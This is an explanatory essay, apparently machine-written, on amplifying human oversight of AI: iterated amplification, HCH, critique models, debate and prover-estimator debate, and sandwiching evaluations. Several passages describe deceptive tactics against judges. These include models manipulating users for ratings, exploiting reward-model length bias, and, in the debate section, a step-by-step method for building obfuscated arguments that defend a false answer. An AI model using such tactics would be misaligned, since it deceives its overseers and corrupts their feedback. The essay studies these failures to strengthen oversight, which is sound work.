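# Amplifying human judgement with AI assistance, and how errors compound over repeated rounds

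## Why human judgement needs help, and what amplification means

Amplification is a technique in AI safety research for extending human judgement to questions that people cannot answer or check on their own. A person works with one or more copies of an AI assistant, and together they reach better answers than the person would alone. Developers then train a new assistant on those answers, give it to the person, and repeat the process. The researcher Paul Christiano developed the idea in blog posts in the mid-2010s, and in 2018 he and two colleagues at OpenAI turned it into a training algorithm called iterated amplification. The aim is to build an AI system that is far more capable than any one person but whose standard for a good answer still comes from people.

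### Where the training signal comes from

A model learns from a training signal, which is information about how well it is doing, such as the right label for a picture, a demonstration to copy, or a score. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sort tasks by what can produce this signal. A short program can score a game of Go. A person can label images, or watch a car and say whether it drove well. Neither can produce the signal for a third group of tasks, such as designing a transit system, setting economic policy, or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these tasks, or take in enough of the material to judge how well a machine did them. A very long proof belongs in this group too, unless someone has written it in a form that a proof-checking program can read.

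Evidence on the long-term health of a transit system takes about ten years to arrive, which is far too slow for training a model on real outcomes. A model trained to imitate human planners would pick up their judgements, which may be far from the best available.

Judging an answer is usually easier than writing one, so chatbot developers came to rely on people to rate models' answers as well as to write good ones. But judging also becomes too hard when the work is long or complicated enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, gives the example of an AI that drafts legal contracts several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would take too long to confirm that even one such contract does what the client wanted. Similarly, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raises the prospect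 of models writing millions of lines of code too complicated for people to follow.

When developers cannot measure the true goal, they tend to pick something measurable that usually goes along with it. This works until a model optimises hard enough that the stand-in no longer tracks the goal, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction, which is a decent sign that a product does society some good. But a system trained with reinforcement learning to maximise reported satisfaction may keep up false appearances or manipulate its users into giving high ratings.

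Human ratings are also a stand-in of this kind. Shah and colleagues note that reward models, which learn to predict what human raters will prefer, tend to favour longer answers. Informative answers may just happen to be long, or raters may like length for its own sake or judge by it when they are tired. Whatever the cause, a model in training will learn to exploit the preference.

### One question through one round

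H is the person whose judgement sets the standard, and X is the assistant. The aided person, written Amplify^H(X), is H working with one or more copies of X. The amplification step assembles this team and gets its answer. In the distillation step that follows, developers train a new X to reproduce the aided person's answers, or to satisfy the aided person's judgements, without the slow teamwork. A round is one amplification step followed by one distillation step.

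Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. The human, H, can't choose well right away, so H splits the question into subquestions, which is called decomposition. One copy of the AI assistant, X, assesses which design is more useful, another compares total costs, and a third looks for risks in each design. Suppose the copies report that the first design serves the outer suburbs better, that the second is a fifth cheaper, and that the first needs a tunnel through bad ground. H weighs the shorter commute against the extra cost and risk and chooses the second design.

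That completes the amplification step. The question and H's final answer go into the training data as a pair, without the subquestions. In the distillation step, X trains on many such pairs until it can give, in one go, roughly the answer that H reached with help. Christiano and colleagues expect that the trained model's internal procedure won't mirror how H split the question. They consider this a strength, because splitting a problem into separate pieces is often an inefficient way to solve it.

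In the next round, H has a better assistant. A comparison that took a whole team last time now takes one copy of X, so H can use it as one step in a larger question, such as how to set a region's entire transport budget. The subanswers have improved too, because H can also split "which design is more useful?" into questions about routes, groups of riders and delays. This works only if the training questions include the subquestions as well as the questions people care about for their own sake. Somebody has to construct that set of questions, a step that is easy to overlook.

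At first X answers at random, so it begins by learning the small answers that H can give unaided. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement that went with the paper, describes this bottom level for network security. A person can split the defence of a network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. A person can also judge whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious. The method needs both abilities, and X has to learn to handle the tasks in between over repeated rounds.

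The help can be quite inefficient. Christiano and colleagues note that if ten copies of X working together do 10% better than one copy, the team's answers are still worth training on. The copies can work one after another, so the problem doesn't have to split into parallel parts, and nobody has to manage rivalry or politics among them. But the help must not make the result worse. If the subanswers mislead H, distillation trains the next assistant to repeat the mistake.

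### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

Game-playing programs already used a similar loop. *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) describes how DeepMind's Go program learned. A neural network took the board position as input and produced a set of promising moves and an estimate of which side would win. Before each move, the program ran 1,600 steps of tree search, using the network to guide the search. This found better moves than the network could suggest alone. The program then trained the network to suggest those moves without a search, and the improved network made later searches better. Researchers call the general method expert iteration, and it has also succeeded in chess, shogi and the board game Hex.

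X corresponds closely to the network's quick suggestions, the aided person to the slow search, and distillation to the training that lets the network skip the search. In both cases, the learner's target moves ahead as the learner improves.

The main difference is where the goal comes from. A game of Go has a winner even when both sides play badly, and that result corrects a network's mistaken ideas about good positions. Amplification has no such result to learn from. Whether one transit design is better than another depends entirely on which subquestions H chose to ask and how much weight H gave each answer. Christiano and colleagues regard this as the point of the method, since X learns the goal along with the skill and nobody has to write the goal down as a formula. It is also the method's greatest weakness, because if H never thinks to ask about wheelchair access, no score drops, and the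 next assistant learns that wheelchair access does not matter.

A reader of the 2017 post raised this objection in the comments, arguing that each Go game has an actual winner, which keeps the network from drifting away from reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general and more likely to be stable, and said this worry was part of the reason for running experiments. Amplification is partly grounded, because H answers the smallest questions directly. How much of that grounding remains after many rounds is an empirical question.

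Christiano argues for giving up the external score because searching for the highest score is dangerous outside a board game. A powerful search for ways to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not keep a system aligned with what people want. Letting the system "think longer" might, if its goals start out close enough to the right ones.

### The ideal limit: HCH

Imagine that distillation lost nothing and the rounds never stopped. H could then put subquestions to a machine that answers exactly as H would, if H had that same machine to consult. Each copy of H can consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano named this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", in a post of January 2016. In the notation above, HCH is whatever satisfies

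HCH = Amplify^H(HCH).

It is a fixed point, meaning that another round of amplification would leave it unchanged. Christiano proposed it as the most precise description available of what a person would conclude with vastly more thought, but acknowledged that it had many problems.

Amplification is supposed to get its power from repeated rounds. Suppose that H always asks three subquestions, and that the first assistant copies H perfectly. The assistant's answer then stands in for the work of four copies of H after one round, thirteen after two, and 88,573 after ten, even though H never splits a question more than once in any round. Real training falls well short of this. Hubinger (2020) points out in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that a model trained to imitate the aided person reaches HCH only with infinite data, model size and training time.

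A commenter on the 2018 repost of Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* observed that the process probably has many fixed points, some of which may be weird. Suppose that H responds to a certain question by passing it to the machine and repeating the reply. Any reply to that question then satisfies the definition, including an absurd one. Specifying that the process starts with the unaided person and builds up from there avoids this problem, because the first reply has to come from H.

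Hubinger raises two doubts about whether even a well-defined HCH would be good enough. First, if some hard problems can only be solved by a sudden insight that a tree of people passing notes cannot reproduce, HCH will fail on them at any size. Second, its safety depends on who is in the tree and what they do, because they could adopt a harmful way of working by accident or on purpose.

### What has to be true

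For a real process with a finite number of rounds, three assumptions carry the weight.

The aided person must judge better than the person or the assistant would alone. Christiano and colleagues call something close to this their key assumption, that a human can coordinate several copies of an AI system to outperform one copy. They support it by noting that human organisations often do much better than individuals. The comparison is fair but a little too favourable, because companies can learn of their mistakes from customers and laboratories from experiments, while the aided person may get no such feedback.

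Training must also preserve what matters in those judgements. X learns from a finite set of examples and is then asked questions outside it. Shah and colleagues distinguish between a flawed training signal and a model that learns a goal that fits the training examples but produces unintended behaviour in new situations. Better oversight addresses the flawed signal but does not by itself prevent the model from learning the wrong goal, so a developer could have excellent aided judges and still distil an untrustworthy assistant from their work.

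Amplification also assumes that errors don't accumulate faster than they are corrected. Each round builds on answers from the round before, so later judgements may rely on mistakes that slipped through. A better assistant may help H catch old mistakes, but it may also make new ones that are harder to see. The assumptions can fail separately, so a process can pass a test of aided judgement in its first round and still become unreliable by the fifth.

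### Where the idea stands in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI presented the 2018 work as very early-stage. Its experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a graph, and used a hand-written program in place of a person. Since then, the wider field has grown more than the original algorithm has. The field is called amplified oversight or scalable oversight, terms that Bridgers, Jain and colleagues treat as synonyms. It includes critiques written by models, debates between models and iterated amplification.

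Shah and colleagues make this field central to Google DeepMind's plans. They want feedback on an AI system's output that is as good as a person could give if they understood all of the system's reasons and could reflect without limit. This goal resembles HCH, but it describes the quality of the feedback and leaves open how to get it. They give iterated amplification only a few lines, alongside recursive reward modelling, a related scheme in which people train helper models on simpler tasks and use them to judge harder ones. They plan to concentrate on debate, in which two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers before a human judge. They chose debate because it has attractive theoretical properties and because researchers can already study parts of it with language models.

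Their list of open problems applies to amplification as much as to debate. People may be biased even on the simple questions at the bottom, so splitting a hard question into simple ones would only move the bias. A model's answer may also rest on good reasons that nobody can put into words, such as a faint statistical pattern across a huge dataset, and these are hard to convey through a method built on questions and answers. Shah and colleagues also suggest repeating the process by using the previous generation of AI, once aligned, to judge the next.

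In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that discussion of scalable oversight had been largely theoretical, and that AI progress might soon change this. In the study it was announcing, a weak model took the place of human supervisors and a stronger model learned from it. Two researchers spent seven days on existing methods and closed 23% of the gap between the weak teacher and the best the strong model could do. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 raised that to 97% in five more days, but their best method brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training systems. Anthropic had deliberately chosen a problem with a single objective score, and amplification has to work without one.

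The most recent work, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), studies people again and groups iterated amplification with debate and AI critics. The researchers tested human raters with and without a model's help on nearly 4,000 safety-related items. They found that people and models make different mistakes, so a team has real room to outperform both, but that it does not do so by default.

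## Choosing how the model helps the person

A model's help does not necessarily make a person a better judge, as Shi and colleagues found with their raters. Whoever runs an amplification process therefore has to decide early what the assistant will do. It can answer subquestions, point out flaws in a finished answer, or argue both sides of a question in front of the person. A process can also combine these roles, for instance by having one copy of X criticise another copy's subanswers.

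### Delegation

In delegation, the person (H) breaks a question into subquestions for copies of the model (X) to answer. H asks them one at a time, so an unexpected answer can change what H asks next. After a fixed number of subquestions, H gives a final answer. H sees the subanswers but not the work behind them, and may see little of the source material. Christiano and colleagues imagine H splitting a question about a hundred-page design document while looking at only small parts of the document.

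Their example of two competing transit designs goes several levels deep. The table shows two levels and marks where someone has to decide what matters as well as find out what is true.

| First split | Second split | Where a value judgement enters |
|---|---|---|
| Which design is more useful? | Which needs does each serve well or badly? | Whose needs count, and for how much |
| | How many people can each carry, and how many will use it? | Hardly at all |
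| | How fast and reliable is each? | In weighing a long wait against a slow ride |
| Which costs less in total? | What are the costs other than money? | In pricing a lost park or a year of roadworks |
| | What will construction cost? | Hardly at all |
| | What will maintenance cost? | Hardly at all |
| | How should costs now weigh against costs later? | In how much the future matters |
| What could go wrong? | (no further split given) | In which risks are acceptable |

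Christiano and colleagues mention value judgements mainly at the point where H combines the subanswers, but the lower levels contain them too. The question about costs now and costs later splits again into interest rates, the return on other uses of the money, and how much people care about the future for its own sake. Suppose one design costs $1,000 million to build and $20 million a year to maintain, and the other costs $800 million and $30 million a year. Over 40 years, counting every dollar equally, the first comes to $1,800 million and the second to $2,000 million. If X discounts future costs at 5% a year, the totals become about $1,343 million and $1,315 million, which makes the second design cheaper. If H is told only that the second design is cheaper, H accepts a view about how much the future matters without knowing it. H can avoid this by asking for the assumptions along with the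 figure, or by answering the discounting question personally.

A clumsy way of splitting a question can still be worth using. One test is to give the main question to two copies of X, one with the subanswers and one without. If the copy with the subanswers does even slightly better, training the other copy on its answers can improve it.

One of the toy tasks in the 2018 paper shows that X can improve with very little help. The task was to find the shortest route across a network, and the key subquestion was which point to visit first. The hand-written program standing in for H queried X for a suggestion, which was usually poor early in training. It then got a second candidate, either by querying X again or by picking a neighbouring point at random. If both were possible first steps, it queried X about distances and kept the closer one. This is a poor way to find routes, but the suggestion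 it keeps is a little better on average than X's first one. X trains on that suggestion, so the next comparison starts from a better one.

### Can people split hard problems?

A program did the splitting in those toy tasks, so they don't show whether people can split real problems. Ought, a research organisation, studied that question with human participants and called the approach factored cognition.

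In an early experiment in autumn 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that need both mathematics and code. Each player had ten minutes, then left notes and code for a new player who had seen none of the earlier work and had no contact with earlier players. The players started 40 problems, spent 48 hours in total, and solved four.

One problem went through 41 players, and a one-line bug was still there at the end, probably because ten minutes was too short to find it. Some players opened ten pages of notes and spent their whole turn reading. The turns that went well tended to begin with a clear, self-contained job. For example, one puzzle needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and a player could write that without understanding the rest.

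Limited time may partly explain why the players solved only four of the 40 problems. Their 48 hours of work averaged 72 minutes per problem, and a person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Fifteen of the chains had five players or fewer. Nobody ran a proper comparison with solo programmers, and the players had little practice at working this way. The relay was also a harsher test than delegation, in which H stays with the question throughout and only the subquestions go to someone without context.

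In 2020 Ought tested whether people can judge an argument when each person sees just one step. An expert read a complete film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure whether the claim was true or false. The expert then built a case for the claim, even if it was false, and a second expert picked quotations from the review to undermine that case. At depth 0, participants saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the case included subclaims that linked the quotations to the claim. Some participants judged whether the subclaims would establish the claim if they were true, and others judged whether the quotations established a particular subclaim. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if every step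 passed.

Over 49 reviews, accuracy was 0.55 at depth 0, 0.65 at depth 1 and 0.69 at depth 2. Rejecting every claim would have scored about 0.51. At depth 2 the method accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because Ought tuned the rule for combining people's estimates after seeing the data, separately for each depth. Two other settings gave 0.59 and 0.55. Participants disagreed widely about the same steps, and the data do not show that depth 2 was really better than depth 1.

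Ought examined nine false claims that had passed under one of the settings and found that in eight, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. No subclaim linked the reviewer's excitement to the political statements, and the second expert could not point this out because the rules allowed only quotations as rebuttals.

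The method failed on true claims for a related reason. A review can show that a film is good without any single sentence saying so, and a few short quotations don't convey that. Somebody who sees one step can check that step, but only somebody who sees the whole can notice what nobody asked. In delegation that is H's job, and it would help for H to use at least one subquestion to ask what the others have left out.

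John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks such results were predictable. He argued in 2022 that anyone who has worked at a company with more than a dozen employees knows that people split intellectual work badly, because good coordinators and clean boundaries between jobs are scarce. A business owner and a lawyer who draft a contract together usually produce a worse one than an owner who knows the law. Many problems do split well, as factories and markets show. But a large question generates many subquestions, and one is enough to spoil the answer if nobody can split it without losing something crucial.

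Wentworth also worries about which messages reach the top of a very large tree of helpers like HCH. A helper far down might ignore its subquestion and return an urgent, persuasive message for the person at the top. Even if everyone in the tree means well, each level passes on whatever it finds compelling. With enough helpers, the message that arrives is the one they were most inclined to pass on, which may have little to do with whether it is true.

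Other researchers replied that copies of a model differ from office workers. Economists trace much of the waste in organisations to people wanting different things, whereas copies that have all learned to do the same job have no careers to protect. Wentworth answered that start-ups of about 20 people with a shared aim also have trouble coordinating, because it is hard to know what somebody else's work costs or is worth. Another reply was that developers can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to teach it to each employee. Wentworth accepted this, but thought the proposals should then focus on that way of cooperating and include testing it on people. A third reply was that a hundred rounds with two subquestions each would approximate an organisation of 2^100 helpers, so much larger than any company that new strategies might become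 possible. This reply is weaker, because bureaucracies don't generally improve as they grow.

The objection is most damaging to HCH, where each person has little time and sees little of the problem. It matters much less for a single round in which H understands the whole question, takes as long as needed, and delegates five well-defined estimates. Later rounds move closer to HCH, as H comes to rely on splits hidden in X's training. Ought's participants also had no AI assistant, unlike the raters in the 2026 trials of subtask delegation.

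Delegation works well when H can explain each part of a question, such as what similar tunnels have cost, in a few lines to someone who knows nothing about the other parts. It is a poor choice for finding a bug that could be anywhere or for judging the tone of a long document.

### Critique

With critique, H starts from a finished answer. X reads the question and the answer and lists what is wrong, ideally quoting the faulty passage each time. H then decides which complaints are valid and how good the answer is. This works when confirming a flaw is easier than finding it, as is usually the case with a bug in a program.

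In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on critiques that people had written, then asked people to find flaws in summaries with and without a model's suggestions. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game. People found about 50% more flaws with the suggestions. When the researchers had other people write deliberately misleading summaries, readers with the suggestions found the planted flaw 50% more often.

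People with the model's suggestions took about as many flaws from them as people without help found in total. If their total was only 50% higher, they must have found roughly half as many flaws by themselves as they would have without the suggestions. Relying on the suggestions this way is reasonable if they are good, but it makes people less likely to find the flaws the model misses.

A model may be able to detect some flaws that it fails to name. Saunders and colleagues compared how well a model could tell that an answer contained some flaw with how well it could say what the flaw was. They found no clear sign that the ability to name flaws was catching up as models grew. A model can therefore rate an answer as probably flawed without naming anything for H to check. Showing H the rating as well as the list of flaws makes some use of this ability, because H then has a reason to look harder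 when the model rates an answer as probably flawed but lists nothing.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) studies critiques of computer code rather than summaries. The researchers needed bugs whose location they knew, so they paid contractors to insert subtle ones into ChatGPT's answers and describe each as if they had caught it in review. The contractors also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the rankings to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family. Planting bugs made the critiques easier to rank, because contractors who knew where the bug was could see at once whether a critique had found it. Contractors disagreed more when they ranked critiques of unaltered code, and training on those rankings produced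 worse critics.

CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. For naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless, even though most of those tasks didn't involve code.

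It also reported bugs that did not exist. Longer critiques catch more real problems but also contain more invented ones, so McAleese and colleagues built a way to adjust the balance. Their system samples 28 critiques and picks the one with the highest score, which includes a bonus for each passage the critique flags. A larger bonus gives H a longer list with more false alarms. The right setting depends on how serious a missed flaw would be compared with the demand on H's time, which is for whoever runs the process to decide. Reviewers who started from the model's critique caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, with fewer invented ones, and wrote more complete reviews than people without help. The assisted reviewers mostly kept or deleted the model's comments, and less often added their own.

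Newer work gives more attention to how a critique affects its reader. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) includes a small trial in which four people rated a paper submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's own reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The averages are close, at 5.25 and 5.75, but the ratings in the trial varied much less. Four people and one paper can't establish much, but we would expect this pattern if the critique anchored everyone to the same verdict. This matters more for amplification than it might for a conference. Judges who have all absorbed the same critique will share its errors, so they are less able to correct one another than judges who err independently. A simple protection is for H to write down a provisional verdict before reading the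 critique.

Researchers have also defined good critiques more precisely. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), people write critiques that a model uses to correct descriptions of videos. Each critique must be accurate, complete and constructive (it must explain how to fix the problem). *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) develops critics for writing tasks, where no answer is simply correct, and scores a critique by how likely it is to help a model revise the text. That is a sensible aim, but it differs from helping a person judge, because a critique can lead to a better draft without helping H see how bad the first one was.

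This kind of help doesn't require a critic model. *ExCritique* (2026) is a visual tool for browsing large numbers of AI-written explanations alongside automatic quality scores. In a controlled study with a short, timed task, people found more of the faulty explanations with it than with a simpler tool.

Critique suits finished work whose flaws H can confirm once they are pointed out, such as code, summaries and calculations. It helps less with a plan whose details are all sound but whose goal is wrong, unless the critic's instructions include questioning the goal. When the critic finds no flaws, H cannot tell whether the answer is good or the critic missed something.

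### Debate

A critic's complaint may itself be hard to judge, so debate lets the other side answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a long, complicated software change. One copy of the assistant (the author) wrote the change, and another (the critic) claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The author traces through the function step by step. The critic disputes one step, a library call, saying that the library does not behave as the author claims. The author cites the documentation, and the critic replies that the system is running a different version of the library. H can now settle the matter by looking up the version number, without having read the rest of the code.

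The debaters have broken the problem into parts, as H does in delegation. But in delegation, an independent copy of X with no stake in the main question answers each subquestion. A debater is trying to win, so H should expect its answers to be one-sided and rely on the opponent to expose what it hides.

The original 2018 proposal included an encouraging theorem that a judge with modest computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, though perhaps only after an astronomically long time. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, which real debaters lack, and this turned out to matter a great deal.

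*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people about physics questions, with one side assigned the wrong answer. Barnes and Christiano found many dishonest tricks and could counter most of them with better rules. For instance, a debater could use a vague phrase and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. To prevent this, they let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that did not know how the debate had continued. They could only approximate this with human debaters, but it is easy with models.

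One trick, which Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, had no fix. A dishonest debater can build a long argument containing an error that neither side can find. Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test shows that it is a product of smaller primes, though nobody has publicly found them. The dishonest debater picks a cutoff and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below the cutoff and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but cannot say which without getting much closer to factoring the number. If the debate turns to one of the claims, the dishonest debater splits that range in two and claims that neither part contains a prime factor.

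A judge who knew that factoring is hard might not be fooled in this case. But Barnes and Christiano found that the same approach worked for every physics question they had been studying, and they describe how to apply it. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and that otherwise has about an even chance of being true. The debater asserts it, uses it as support, and repeats the process. Each subclaim sounds like something an honest debater would say, but if ten of them are independent, the chance that they are all true is about one in a thousand, so the debater almost certainly has some false ones to build on.

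The judge cannot distrust an argument just because it is long, since honest arguments are often long too. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, one debater says it is sound and the other says there must be a mistake somewhere. The steps that the judge checks are all correct in the honest argument and almost all correct in the dishonest one. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, less than half of each argument took about 30 steps, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is short enough to search for flaws, or if it would still hold despite several flaws. They also thought the problem applied to iterated amplification, where a mistake can go unnoticed in a deep tree of subanswers in the same way.

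### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, argues for an answer. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true.

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim in question is true.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
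3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, and the prover earns a reward if these bear out what it said about the earlier one.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the new claim, and the two repeat the process.
5. At the last level H judges the claim directly, and the rules score the estimator's probability against H's verdict.

The prover's reward in each round is

w × a × (v − p).

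Here p is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim. A random draw, using the estimator's new probabilities, decides which subclaims are true, and v is 1 if the claim then comes out true and 0 if it doesn't. The prover sets a to +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The weight w grows each round, so that catching an error by the estimator late in the debate makes up for the prover's earlier losses. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

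Suppose a dishonest prover splits a claim into four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. In ordinary debate, the honest side has to choose one to attack and will probably choose wrongly. The estimator can instead give each subclaim a probability of 75%. If the prover picks one at random and says "too low", it has a three in four chance of being right and gaining 0.25, and a one in four chance of being wrong and losing 0.75, so on average it gains nothing. To gain on average, the prover would have to know which subclaim is false, and in an obfuscated argument it doesn't know this.

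Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover there is an estimator that limits the prover's gains in this way while using only moderately more computation than the prover. The bound contains the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 128 for two subclaims and about ten billion for ten, so each claim has to be split into only a few subclaims. The proof shows only that such an estimator exists. Its construction uses the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so training has to find an estimator some other way.

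An estimator could win against an honest prover by slightly lowering the probability of every subclaim until a correct argument looked doubtful. The theorem therefore guarantees the honest prover a reward only if the argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

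The paper's example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If those are picked at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, so ε is 1/4. The conclusion is certain to flip, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 100 steps, all of which must be right, one wrong step chosen at random gives each step only a 1% chance of being the bad one, but the proof fails every time, so ρ is 100. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels. For three levels, that means 64 for the drug studies and a million for the proof.

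The protocol rejects obfuscated arguments, but it also rejects a correct answer if the prover can't find a stable argument for it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) says that getting no answer is safer than getting a false one, but that the method won't be much use if this happens to a large share of the questions that matter. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, point out that stable arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports the truth, though a human judge may be unable to tell whether the evidence is independent. Mathematical proofs tend not to meet this condition, and for those Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the debaters for a proof that a computer can check.

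Beth Barnes, replying to Brown-Cohen and Irving, praised the technical work but said it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The original difficulty was telling long honest arguments from long dishonest ones, and this protocol rejects both when they are fragile. Irving agreed. How much the protocol helps depends on how many important questions have sturdy arguments, which nobody has measured. An early version of the proof also defined stability incorrectly, and three researchers who have since joined as authors found and fixed the error.

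The first attempt to train models this way did not work. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used questions about long passages and Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 0.6 with no clear improvement, and in a sample debate its probabilities stayed near 50%. The prover hardly changed during training, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can teach, and say that lack of scale does not explain the failure. Their experiment can't support the claim about scale, because the models were tiny by 2026 standards, the debates were shallow, and no test included obfuscated arguments. It does show that a theorem about the best strategy doesn't guarantee that a model will learn that strategy.

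Debate is most promising for disputes that narrow to a small point H can check, and for conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence. Both debaters need to know roughly the same things, or one can hide a flaw that the other will not see. If H is consistently biased about the small claims that debates narrow to, the debaters will learn to steer towards that bias.

### The three forms compared

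| | Delegation | Critique | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What H sees | Answers to H's own subquestions | A finished answer and a list of flaws | Two opposed cases, narrowing to one small claim |
| What X does | Answers each subquestion separately | Finds and explains flaws | Argues for an answer, or attacks or doubts it |
| Questions that suit it | Those with parts that make sense alone | Those where flaws are easy to confirm | Those with a checkable crux or much independent evidence |
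| How it fails | Nobody asks the crucial subquestion; context gets lost | Missed or invented flaws; everyone anchors on one critique | A flaw that neither side can locate; fragile but true arguments lose |

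## Testing whether the aided person judges better

Amplification is for questions that people can't answer alone, so its results are hard to score when nobody knows the right answer. Agreement among aided people doesn't show that they are right, because they may all have picked up the same mistake from the assistant.

### Sandwiching

The usual solution is to test participants on questions that are too hard for them but not for experts. For example, lawyers might write down the right answers to questions about contract law, and people with no legal training might then answer the same questions with a model's help. The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability falls between that of the participants and that of the experts. The experts are not involved again until the scoring. If the help works, participants should come closer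 to the experts' answers than they or the model would alone.

Bowman and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2022, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants chatted with a language model about two sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, and QuALITY, which asks about long passages. People with the model outscored both the model alone and people alone, which was encouraging because an ordinary chat is about the simplest form of help.

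Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed those conversations in *Confirmation bias* and suggest a less flattering explanation: participants may simply have answered the question themselves when they knew the answer and copied the model when they didn't. This fits the finding that, on MMLU, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to get the answer right. The finding doesn't prove that talking longer did harm, as people probably talk longer about questions they find hard.

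That strategy can produce a high score. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers for certain, and the model is right 65% of the time on every kind of question. Copying the model on the other 70% of questions adds 45.5 points, for a total of 75.5%. The team scores higher than either member alone, even though the person hasn't caught any errors by questioning the model. The advantage comes entirely from what the person already knew, so it shrinks as models answer more of those same questions correctly.

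A sandwiching test is more informative when the participants know very little about the subject at the start. Even then, it covers only questions that some expert can answer. Later rounds of amplification are supposed to answer questions that no expert can, so a good result on legal questions that lawyers can check is only indirect evidence about those that no lawyer can settle.

### Opportunity and risk

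An overall accuracy figure can't distinguish copying from judgement. Shi and colleagues get further by comparing people's answers with the model's, item by item. Opportunity is the share of items that people get right and the model gets wrong. Risk is the share that people get wrong and the model gets right. For unaided people and the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, the results were:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
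|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

The model alone scored 65.3%. That includes 15.5 points where people were wrong, so both were right on 49.8%. Only people were right on another 12.7%, so their own score was 62.5%.

A perfect chooser would see both answers to each item and always pick a right one if there is one. It would score 78.0%, which is the model's score plus the opportunity (65.3 + 12.7) and also the people's score plus the risk (62.5 + 15.5). Its gain over whichever is better alone is therefore the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, here 12.7 points. If the risk were zero, people would already be right wherever the model was, and adding the model's answers could not improve on theirs.

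In practice, no rule can always tell whether to use the person's answer or the model's. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average score was 0.3 points below that of the person or the model alone, whichever did better.

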